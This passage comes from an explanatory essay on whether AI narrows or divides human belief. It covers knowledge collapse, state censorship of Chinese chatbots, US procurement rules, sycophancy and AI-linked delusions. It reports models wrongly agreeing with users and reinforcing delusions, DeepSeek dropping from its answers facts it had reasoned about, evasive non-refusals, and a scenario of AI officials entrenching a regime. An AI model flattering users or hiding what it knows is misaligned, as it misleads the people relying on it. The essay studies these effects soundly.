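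Retraining the model on the writers' own work therefore changes the style they move towards but not how close together they end up. But they stay apart because their preferred styles never change. People may well hold on to their tastes in this way, but they are supposed to revise their beliefs about facts when evidence comes in. This leaves them more exposed to apparent evidence that only repeats what people already believe.

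### When learning stops paying

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors Kong and Ozdaglar examine whether people will keep supplying the new information that such a loop needs. They derive their argument mathematically, starting from the observation that most decisions need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor has to know how a disease works in general and what is wrong with this particular patient. In the model, knowledge about the patient is worthless without the general knowledge.

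When people make the effort to learn, they get both at once. A software engineer who tracks down a strange bug repairs their own system and also finds out something that would help other engineers. The repair is the engineer's reward. The contribution to everyone else's knowledge is a by-product, so people take no account of it when they decide how much effort to make. General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and new technologies keep appearing. If X is the precision of what a community knows (one divided by the variance of its error) and E is its members' total effort, then the precision next period, X′, follows from

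1/X′ = 1/(X + aE) + s

where a is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields and s is the amount by which the world changes.

The AI system in this model advises the doctor on what is wrong with a particular patient. The advice improves the doctor's decisions today but makes the doctor's own effort less worthwhile, so the doctor puts in less. The community's general knowledge then grows more slowly than it goes out of date. With less general knowledge to apply, effort becomes even less worthwhile, and the next cohort of doctors puts in less still. This happens even though each doctor is right to use the advice.

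Whether general knowledge disappears depends on how sharply people cut their effort when they gain less from it, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4. Suppose that general knowledge has already shrunk to almost nothing and then shrinks a further hundredfold. The effort needed to maintain it falls ten-thousandfold. If the elasticity is 3, people's actual effort falls only a thousandfold, which is more than enough to maintain what is left, so knowledge recovers. If it is 5, their effort falls a hundred-thousandfold, which is too little to maintain what is left, so the rest disappears.

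Below 4, more accurate AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge but can't start a self-reinforcing collapse. Above 4, a community keeps its general knowledge if it has enough, but loses all of it after falling below a critical level. More accurate AI raises that level, and beyond a certain accuracy the community eventually loses its general knowledge however much it starts with. The change is abrupt, so a community can seem to be doing well at one level of accuracy but face this collapse at a slightly higher one.

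On this account, people's welfare rises as AI becomes more accurate, then falls after what MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, calls a "sweet spot". When a community shares knowledge extremely well, the most beneficial accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy that causes collapse. That fraction is more than 80% in the fragile case, where the elasticity is above 4, so the most beneficial AI would not be far from a disastrous one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI advice less precise. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always helps.

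*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. An elasticity of four would be high. It would mean that people who found learning 10% less rewarding cut their effort by about a third. Doctors can't easily do that, because their training is compulsory, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that professional standards make collapse less likely. *Cognitive Commons* also considers deliberately imprecise AI mostly infeasible, both politically and competitively. A company that made its own product less precise would presumably lose customers to one that didn't.

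Its other main objection is that it is increasingly hard to assume AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they assume that AI can add general knowledge, some general knowledge always survives the collapse, though the same forces operate as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort. How much survives depends on how much AI contributes. This seems to me the weakest part of the gloomy result, because AI's contribution to research is growing.

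Acemoglu and colleagues cite other researchers' work for the empirical part of the argument. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell as people took their questions to chatbots. People also read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings fit the prediction that people stop contributing to shared knowledge, but they don't show that programmers or readers know less than before, and the elasticity remains unknown.

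This collapse differs from the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues describe, because the people in the economic model know exactly how uncertain their general knowledge is and so aren't misled by it. If real people can't tell that a medical guideline is out of date, the same loss of effort would leave them confidently following it.

### People who think alike

The danger discussed so far is that people receive the same information. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that people also come to write, see and reason alike. Similar reasoning is the main link to shared errors. People who approach problems in the same way tend to fail on the same ones, so their mistakes are more correlated than those of people who use different methods.

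The evidence on language is the most direct. When researchers used language models to polish Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and the author's age, gender, personality and politics became harder to predict. People who are judged for their dialect may welcome this, but polishing also removes some useful information. For example, people at risk of Alzheimer's disease often start to drop small words and repeat themselves, and a doctor who sees only their polished emails could miss these signs.

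Researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values a thousand times, with its randomness set high. The answers varied far less than those of people from different countries, and were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. A chatbot can affect people's views through what it leaves out. When people recall an event together, they reinforce the details that somebody mentions and tend to forget the rest. Sourati and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could have the same effect on millions of users at once. Drawing on older research into the mass media, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that people consider the subjects they come across most easily to be the important ones, so a few widely used models could influence what voters argue about even if all their answers were true.

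In experiments on creativity, people who had help from ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, than people without it. Less creative writers gained the most. But the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were more similar to one another. As in the bridge story, each person did better while the group covered less ground, and here researchers have observed it in real people. However, they measured how similar the ideas were, and a group with similar ideas isn't necessarily wrong about anything.

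In another experiment, researchers had GPT-4o learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule while a few broke it. When told to reason step by step, which usually makes models more accurate, it took four times as long to learn the right labels because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. If most people reasoned with tools like that, they might all be slow to notice the same exceptions.

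Sourati and colleagues concede that too much diversity is harmful, since people need some common language and method to work together. They also say that no study has followed people for years to see whether their own reasoning narrows, or whether it recovers when they stop using chatbots. Much of the evidence concerns models now several generations old, and the article is an opinion piece that collects findings that support one conclusion.

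### Words that get settled too early

In 2023, a new state law required a school district in Iowa to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". Instead of reviewing every book, the district's staff asked ChatGPT whether books contained such depictions. The Bible contains passages that allude to sex, and reasonable people could disagree about whether any of them depict it, but a yes or no answer from a chatbot hides that disagreement.

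*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the arguments through which people would normally work out what they mean by it. For example, the most "qualified" candidate for a job could be the most productive, the best leader or the one who gets on best with colleagues. Until the employer decides which of these matters, there is no right answer for the model to find, so Condorcet's theorem, which requires one, doesn't apply.

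People and institutions routinely settle ambiguous terms, and often have to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. The same few systems handle an enormous number of cases, users tend to take the reply as the answer instead of one view among several, and there is usually no appeal. Judges, by comparison, can avoid settling a question too soon by deciding a case on narrow grounds or refusing to hear it because the dispute isn't ripe. When they do rule, they have to give reasons that a later court can reject.

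An arbitrary early choice of definition can become hard to undo and can produce factual errors that are hard to find. Suppose social scientists have a model label a million posts as "toxic" or not. The model applies some definition of toxicity, perhaps one that counts angry posts about injustice. Other researchers download the labels and treat them as the truth, and soon a literature on the causes of toxicity depends on a decision nobody remembers making. A later team that uses the same labels to check those findings will confirm them.

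Gur-Arieh and colleagues rightly present this as a conceptual argument supported by examples. Some of their own evidence points away from a single shared meaning. Different models apply different definitions of hate speech, and in one study a panel of models disagreed on 85% of the scenarios when judging which of several actions would be best for humanity. Users can also generally get the competing definitions of a word if they ask a chatbot for them, so the collapse into one meaning depends partly on how people ask. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that agreement between the models would be worse, because it would give people the impression that there was only ever one correct reading.

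They also worry about who makes the choice. Parents in Iowa who dislike a school board's reading of the law can complain at its meetings and vote against its members. If the board has left the reading to a chatbot, the people who most influenced it work for a company in another state and may never have considered the question.

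## The case that a government could decide what AI systems say

The company whose chatbot judged the Iowa library books had no stake in the answer, but governments often have one. In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, several thousand of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Germany announced in 1943 that it had found graves there. The Soviet government blamed the Germans for the killing and kept to that story until 1990. It controlled the Soviet Union's newspapers, publishers and schools throughout, but it couldn't stop Polish families from remembering or Polish exiles from publishing the evidence in the West.

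The fear about AI is that a future government could make such a story last. For that to happen, several things would have to be true at once:

- A few AI systems answer most of people's questions.
- The government can compel the companies behind all of them.
- It can keep people away from the alternatives.
- The slant doesn't spoil the systems for everything else people use them for.
- People have no independent way to check the answers.
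- Later models learn from the slanted record, so the false account outlives the officials who ordered it.

Long chains like this usually deserve scepticism. If each of the six conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all six would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. But the conditions are linked, because a government that can compel every AI company can probably block foreign websites too. If two conditions each have a 70% chance and each of the others is 95% likely once those two hold, the chance of all six is 0.7² × 0.95⁴, or about 40%. I made these numbers up to illustrate why it is better to ask how many of the conditions hold together in one country than how likely each one is in general.

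In the United States, two companies handle most of the prompts people send to AI assistants. But only about half of adults use chatbots, so these companies don't yet answer most of the questions people ask. China has far more AI services, but the same regulator oversees all those open to the public.

### Ways to change an answer

A government that wanted a chatbot to blame Germany for Katyn could start by making the company delete every page that describes Soviet guilt from the training text. A model trained on the rest would have little basis for giving the true account, and rewriting its instructions would not fix that. This method is slow, because it requires training a new model, and hard to do thoroughly, because the truth about Katyn also appears in film reviews, obituaries and family histories in many languages.

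Post-training is a cheaper way to control what a model says. Graders mark down answers that blame the Soviet police until the model refuses the question or gives the official version. Much of the knowledge probably stays in the model. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, cites a comparison in which the Chinese model DeepSeek included sensitive facts in the reasoning it wrote out before answering, then omitted or reworded them in its final answers. Copies of a model also keep the bias that post-training creates. DeepSeek publishes its models' internal numbers so that anyone can run a copy, and researchers who did so on their own machines found that the censorship was still there.

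Adding a line to the system prompt is the quickest method, but the model may apply a loosely worded line to questions its writer never considered.

An output filter is a separate program that checks questions and answers, by keyword or with a second model, and blocks whatever it flags. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, encountered one when they tested Alibaba's model Qwen, whose service sometimes returned the error "data_inspection_failed" instead of an answer. Such a filter covers only the company's own service, so it doesn't affect downloaded copies of the model.

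A government can leave the choice among these methods to each company by requiring a licence and setting a test for getting one. The company can then find the cheapest way to pass, much as in China's system.

### China's rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires companies to make answers more accurate, but does not specify which duty comes first when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

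Under the measures, a company is responsible for what its model writes, as the producer of that content. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require it to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator.

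*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the details of the assessment. The standard is formally a recommendation, but CEIAS reports that companies have to meet it to get approval for a public launch.

The standard first requires a company to sample each source of training text, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. For example, if 60 of a foreign newspaper's 1,000 articles contained banned political content, the company could not use the other 940 either, including the football reports. If only 40 did, it could filter those out and train on the rest.

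To test the finished model, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 listed risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, national image and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses everything about China would fail. The model has to give acceptable answers on many political subjects, which gives the company a reason to teach it the official account.

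Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they must update at least weekly, so a newly sensitive name could be on every company's list within a week.

The companies write the test questions themselves, which is an obvious weakness in the system. CEIAS points out that a company could fill the bank of questions its model should answer with very tame ones, and pass even if the model refuses many other innocent questions. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

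But the regulator does have real power over companies. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 AI services had filed by the end of October 2026, and another 955 apps and features that run on filed models had registered. CEIAS gives the corresponding figures for November 2025 as 611 and 306. Both numbers have at least doubled in a year, so Chinese users have more brands to choose from, but they can't avoid the regulator by switching between them.

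Companies sometimes act before a rule takes effect. Shortly before new rules on humanlike AI began on 15 July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew the custom chatbots that users had made (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Not all enforcement concerns politics. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes this year's increase in enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to rules for particular sectors.

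### What the models do

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

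The models that did answer were sometimes wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

A model's weakness could explain an answer like that, but it can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models, which was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules cause the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a cause. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

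Liu and colleagues used newer models and a cleaner design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, tested in English, refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

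General caution can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points between identical requests. Chinese law can't fully explain the pattern either, because four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Those refusals may reflect concern for users' safety from the police, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (54%) than requests that criticised it without organising anyone (42%). This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could get people to organise, whether for or against the government.

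Counting refusals can miss a lot of this control. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. People who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not notice if they get a polite answer about lawful channels instead.

CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cooking to political opposition. Another model, Claude, scored how much of each answer had been replaced by Chinese official messaging. When asked in English how Australia sees the international order, Kimi, one of the four models, wrote one sentence about Australia and then described the peaceful policies of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, official messaging replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of responses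 in English and 59% of those in Chinese.

These percentages are less certain than those of Liu and colleagues. CEIAS asked each question once per language and used a single AI judge. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts, and some hosts may have added their own instructions.

The share also varied widely among the Chinese models on those ten topics in English, from 8% for Zhipu's GLM to 41% for Kimi. The rules seem to limit the models' answers without making them all the same. Taiwan comes closest to an exception. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan itself, even about its food, official messaging appeared in more than half of GLM's answers and nearly all of Qwen's.

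### Company choice and government purchasing

The clearest American attempts to change a chatbot's politics came from a company, xAI, rather than the government. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised.

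No official had ordered these changes, and xAI didn't need anyone's permission to make them. Other companies didn't have to follow. People noticed almost at once because Grok answers in public on X, but they might take much longer to notice a milder slant in private conversations.

The US government has mostly tried to influence models as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty. Its main example of an ideology to exclude is diversity, equity and inclusion.

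OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, instructs agencies on how to apply the order. Companies that want contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts models under free, open-source licences. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memo lets companies evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

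The policy has since spread to more contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted an AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version, which includes some changes that industry groups had asked for, took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). By 23 October, the Pentagon had issued its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

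An American company that rejects these conditions loses the government as a customer, while a Chinese company that rejects the 2023 measures can lose the right to serve the public. The American company can also sell the government a version with a separate system prompt, without changing the chatbot everyone else uses.

Still, the government's purchasing conditions could affect the models the public uses, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model that suits its largest customers than to maintain two. Someone in government also has to decide what counts as ideological, and a president could apply that word to a true statement. Because companies evaluate their own models, the current policy is a weak way to impose a false account or to prevent one.

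### Going elsewhere

Pan and Xu note that China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Article 20 of the 2023 measures lets the regulator tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break its rules.

The block is incomplete. The measures don't apply to organisations that use AI without offering it to the public, so they don't stop a university from running an uncensored model for its own staff. People can also use software that disguises their connections. But a government doesn't need to stop everyone. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who argues that censorship often works by making information inconvenient to get. Most people won't bother to find out about an event they have never heard of.

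This condition mostly holds for ordinary Chinese users. It doesn't hold in the United States, where people can switch between chatbots, search engines and newspapers in seconds. It also doesn't hold for the world as a whole, because AI systems from rival countries portray the same political figures differently, as Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*.

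### Whether a slant spoils the product

Levitz argued in Vox that it is hard to add political bias to a model without making it less useful. We have good reason to expect this because facts depend on one another. The diaries and letters in the Katyn graves stopped in the spring of 1940, and German troops didn't reach the area until the summer of 1941. A model that blames Germany for the killings therefore has to get a date wrong, leave out the diaries or contradict itself. If post-training teaches it to be careless with evidence in general, it will also do worse at legal and engineering work.

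Grok's trouble in July 2025 supports Levitz's argument. xAI wanted a less conventional chatbot, but the result was one that no business could offer its customers. However, the change was hasty, and Grok still leaned further right than its main American rivals in Burn-Murdoch's simulation. A modest difference like that evidently doesn't ruin the product, whether or not xAI intended it.

Chinese models are stronger evidence against Levitz's claim. CEIAS notes that they do well on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, even though their makers must follow the censorship rules. Their makers mostly seem to avoid the Katyn problem by teaching the model to withhold an answer. This doesn't require a consistent false history, because a model can have the right dates and still refuse to discuss who carried out the massacre.

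The bias does have drawbacks, as the answer about Australia shows. CEIAS also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time. Severe flaws were up to 50% more likely when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, such as the program's use in Tibet. Buyers in Estonia might well choose another model for these reasons, but a factory in Guangdong that uses the model to sort invoices may never notice the bias.

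Nor do the costs seem to be unavoidable. Qwen followed the official line in 86% of its English answers about other countries' Taiwan policies, but its average across the ten most affected topics was only about 14%. If Taiwan policy was one of the ten, as its score suggests, the average for the other nine was about 6%:

(10 × 14% − 86%) / 9 = 6%

So a company can apparently train a model to be strict on one subject without much effect on others. However, CEIAS measured only how much Chinese messaging displaced the answer, so Qwen may also have omitted facts or chosen flattering words without affecting its score. The China Media Project found signs that an earlier Qwen treated China differently from other countries. Its internal instructions were to keep answers about China positive, but to be neutral and objective about Kenya or Belgium.

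Levitz's argument therefore seems to hold for crude, sweeping bias but not for narrow bias. That is a problem because a government may need to falsify only a few subjects to stay in power.

Censorship through AI also harms the government, which could end up misinformed along with the public. Rulers learn about corrupt officials and failing policies partly from people's complaints. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that refuses to help even with harmless criticism deprives rulers of some of that information.

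### Whether people can check

People can recognize some official falsehoods from everyday experience. A worker who hasn't been paid for three months won't believe a chatbot's claim that wages are rising. But experience is little help in judging claims about events before a person's lifetime, which may be why official falsehoods about history last so long.

People also check an answer only if they suspect it is wrong, and a made-up answer, such as the one describing Liu Xiaobo as Japanese, may give them no reason to. Checking can also be risky. The Chinese standard requires companies to detect banned input and restrict users who keep entering it, and the 2023 measures require them to report illegal use to the authorities. A curious student might reasonably decide not to ask again because of these rules.

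This evidence doesn't show how many people in China believe the models' answers. Many grew up with censored media and may be better at interpreting official language than people elsewhere.

### Making the account permanent

Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left some events, including many protests, largely absent from the Chinese text on which companies train their models. Chatbots can widen these gaps. If a model won't discuss an event, students who use it won't write about the event, and their essays enter the next model's training text. The 5% rule then keeps out some sources that could have filled the gap. A government would be deliberately maintaining the kind of loop that The Lock-in Hypothesis said could arise by accident.

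This condition partly holds inside China but not worldwide, although some state media text does get into foreign companies' training data. Libraries in Taipei and London keep texts that Beijing can't edit. Beijing also can't edit older models that people have downloaded, so a model saved on a hard drive in 2025 will still contain the same information in 2050.

The worst case would be a catastrophe because it would be permanent. The lie about Katyn lasted 47 years and did great harm, but when it ended, people could read the documents, put up memorials and correct the textbooks. If a false account could never end, nobody could repair the damage, and later decisions that depended on it would go wrong too.

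*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how a regime might become permanent. It lists what has usually brought down stable regimes, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies or social changes that favour different values, and rebellion from within. It argues that AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, could remove these causes one by one.

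A regime could store many digital copies of a detailed record of its aims and repair any that became corrupted. AI officials could carry out those aims without growing old, and the regime could check them against the original record to make sure their loyalties hadn't drifted. AI soldiers and police wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd. If the regime had no serious rival, very little would be left to overthrow it, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years. They argue that this is technically possible, not that it is likely.

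No government is close to this today. The officials who run China's system will retire and die, and their successors may want different things, as Mikhail Gorbachev did when he admitted that the Soviets had carried out the Katyn massacre. China also has powerful rivals with their own archives and models, and even a dishonest rival can expose a lie. Nazi Germany announced the discovery of the Katyn graves in 1943 as propaganda, while committing far larger massacres, but it correctly blamed the Soviets.

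## The case that AI will divide people instead

AI systems may give people different answers, although the arguments for and against convergence assume that a great many people will get the same ones. A landlord and a tenant who ask whether rent control causes housing shortages could get different answers because one chatbot adapts to each of them, or because they pick different chatbots whose politics suit them. People in different countries may also come to depend on national systems that give conflicting accounts of the same events.

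### How a chatbot learns to agree

Sycophancy can begin with the comparisons that people make during post-training. A common method turns their choices into a score for every answer, fitted so that the odds of people preferring answer A to answer B are e^(score of A − score of B). Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty, β, for straying from the original model. If the model was equally likely to give either of two answers, the ideal result of training is

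odds of the preferred answer = e^(difference in score / β)

Training can turn graders' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose graders choose the answer that agrees with them 59% of the time. The two answers' scores then differ by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If β is 0.1, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 97% of the time.

The 59% figure comes from real data in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta of three public collections of such choices. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. But the preference was often strongest where the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, people favored the more agreeable answer in some collections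 and the less agreeable one in others. The team didn't train a model on these choices, so it's unclear how much undeserved agreement such training would produce.

When models grade answers, their guidelines can accidentally reward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write guidelines for 20 pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Small models trained on these guidelines wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The gap is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble.

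### Memory and long conversations

An agreeable model needs some information about each user's views before it can divide people by agreeing with them. It can get this from the conversation, as users express more of their opinions. The model's earlier agreement is also part of the text it is continuing, which may make further agreement more likely. Many chatbots now also have a memory that stores notes from past chats and adds them to later prompts.

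Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how information about a user affects 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to elicit wrongful agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented user before the message raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 29%. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The user's profile raised the rate for every model, but the increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the much older GPT-4o Mini. Companies can evidently build a model that is hardly affected by such a profile, though the messages were artificial and don't show how often any of these models wrongly agrees with users in ordinary use.

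A long conversation that revealed a user's personality raised wrongful agreement by about two points, while one about science and maths slightly reduced it. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the question, so the drift doesn't simply grow as a conversation gets longer.

Another result may matter more for society. When the models had no user profile, they wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of those from users who welcomed it. If that holds outside the test, chatbots will correct people who are willing to listen more often than people who aren't.

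Some evidence also comes from real users. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles had the largest effect, raising excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the full chat history, and traced much of it to the step that turns chats into notes. A note may record the user's belief but leave out the discussion in which the chatbot questioned it.

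The most direct evidence on politics comes from a small test of ChatGPT in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). Researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to tell it that a user held opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers changed with the politics it inferred. When it had no information about the user's opinions, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users, so conservatives would presumably see the bigger change.

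### Delusions

At the extreme, a chatbot can help someone build a picture of the world that nobody else shares. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she and others were plotting against him. Soelberg had a history of mental illness, which makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. The cause is also uncertain in what Longreads describes as the first case of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal. The patient, a woman treated in San Francisco, had no history of psychosis, but her doctors recorded earlier depression and anxiety, stimulant use and lack of sleep.

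In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in Philosophy & Technology in 2026), the University of Exeter philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can hallucinate with AI as well as believe what it invents, which is the more common worry. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place across a person and the tools they use, such as a notebook for somebody with a poor memory. A notebook only stores a suspicion, but a chatbot can accept it, add details and suggest what it means, and the person can then build on the reply. Their exchange can produce a delusion that neither would have produced alone. In an interview with Osler, Nautilus recounts how a man tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth at Windsor Castle in 2021 with the encouragement of his Replika chatbot.

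Other people can generally recognise a false belief that only one person holds, unlike a mistake that everyone shares. But they can help only if that person still listens to them, and an AI companion that is always available and seldom objects makes it easier to stop listening.

Osler doubts that companies will fix this, expecting less sycophancy to reduce engagement and therefore profits. When OpenAI released a less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained and the company promised to make it "warmer and friendlier", according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*. Law firms may well pay for accuracy, as Levitz argued, but many people who use chatbots at home evidently want company from them.

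Nobody has a reliable figure for how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 people a week, including people who would have been ill anyway. Even these private delusions have much in common. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that Morrin and his colleagues repeatedly found the same themes, such as a revelation about the nature of reality or a belief that the AI is divine.

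Such cases are too rare to split a society, but the same process could have a weaker effect on ordinary opinions. No study has yet measured how often this happens.

### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Among 293 Americans who could choose between the bots after seeing examples of each bot's outlets, 89% of liberals took the left-wing one and 64% of conservatives took the right-wing one.

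This sorting didn't give the two camps separate facts. The left-wing bot labelled about 90% of headlines correctly, and the right-wing bot labelled 80% to 91% correctly, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true. But both bots had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, and a company that wanted to please partisans might leave that rule out.

Americans' chatbot use doesn't divide neatly along party lines. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting people who lean towards each party. Grok is the obvious choice for conservatives who distrust other chatbots, but Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that only 8% of adults use it. Republicans and leaners make up 45% of adults, so even if every Grok user were one of them, fewer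 than one in five would use it. A less reliable survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions found ChatGPT slightly more popular with Republicans than with Democrats.

Partisan sorting is clearer on X, where people who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican and those who ask its rival Perplexity lean Democratic, according to research that *Fact-check?* (2026) summarises. Trust is becoming more partisan too, with Democrats drifting away from OpenAI, the market leader. Despite complaints about "woke AI", OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap is now 12 points, according to a poll published by Axios (2026).

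Switching chatbots also matters only if they differ. In tests on Sweden's 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions, so a Swede who switched between them over politics would have gained little. GPT was more neutral, and Grok differed from the others on several claims about migration, crime and gender.

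### An encyclopedia built to disagree

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Elon Musk has called "Wokepedia". The company's model writes the articles. It is the most ambitious attempt so far to use AI to dissent from a mainstream source, and researchers have compared the two in detail.

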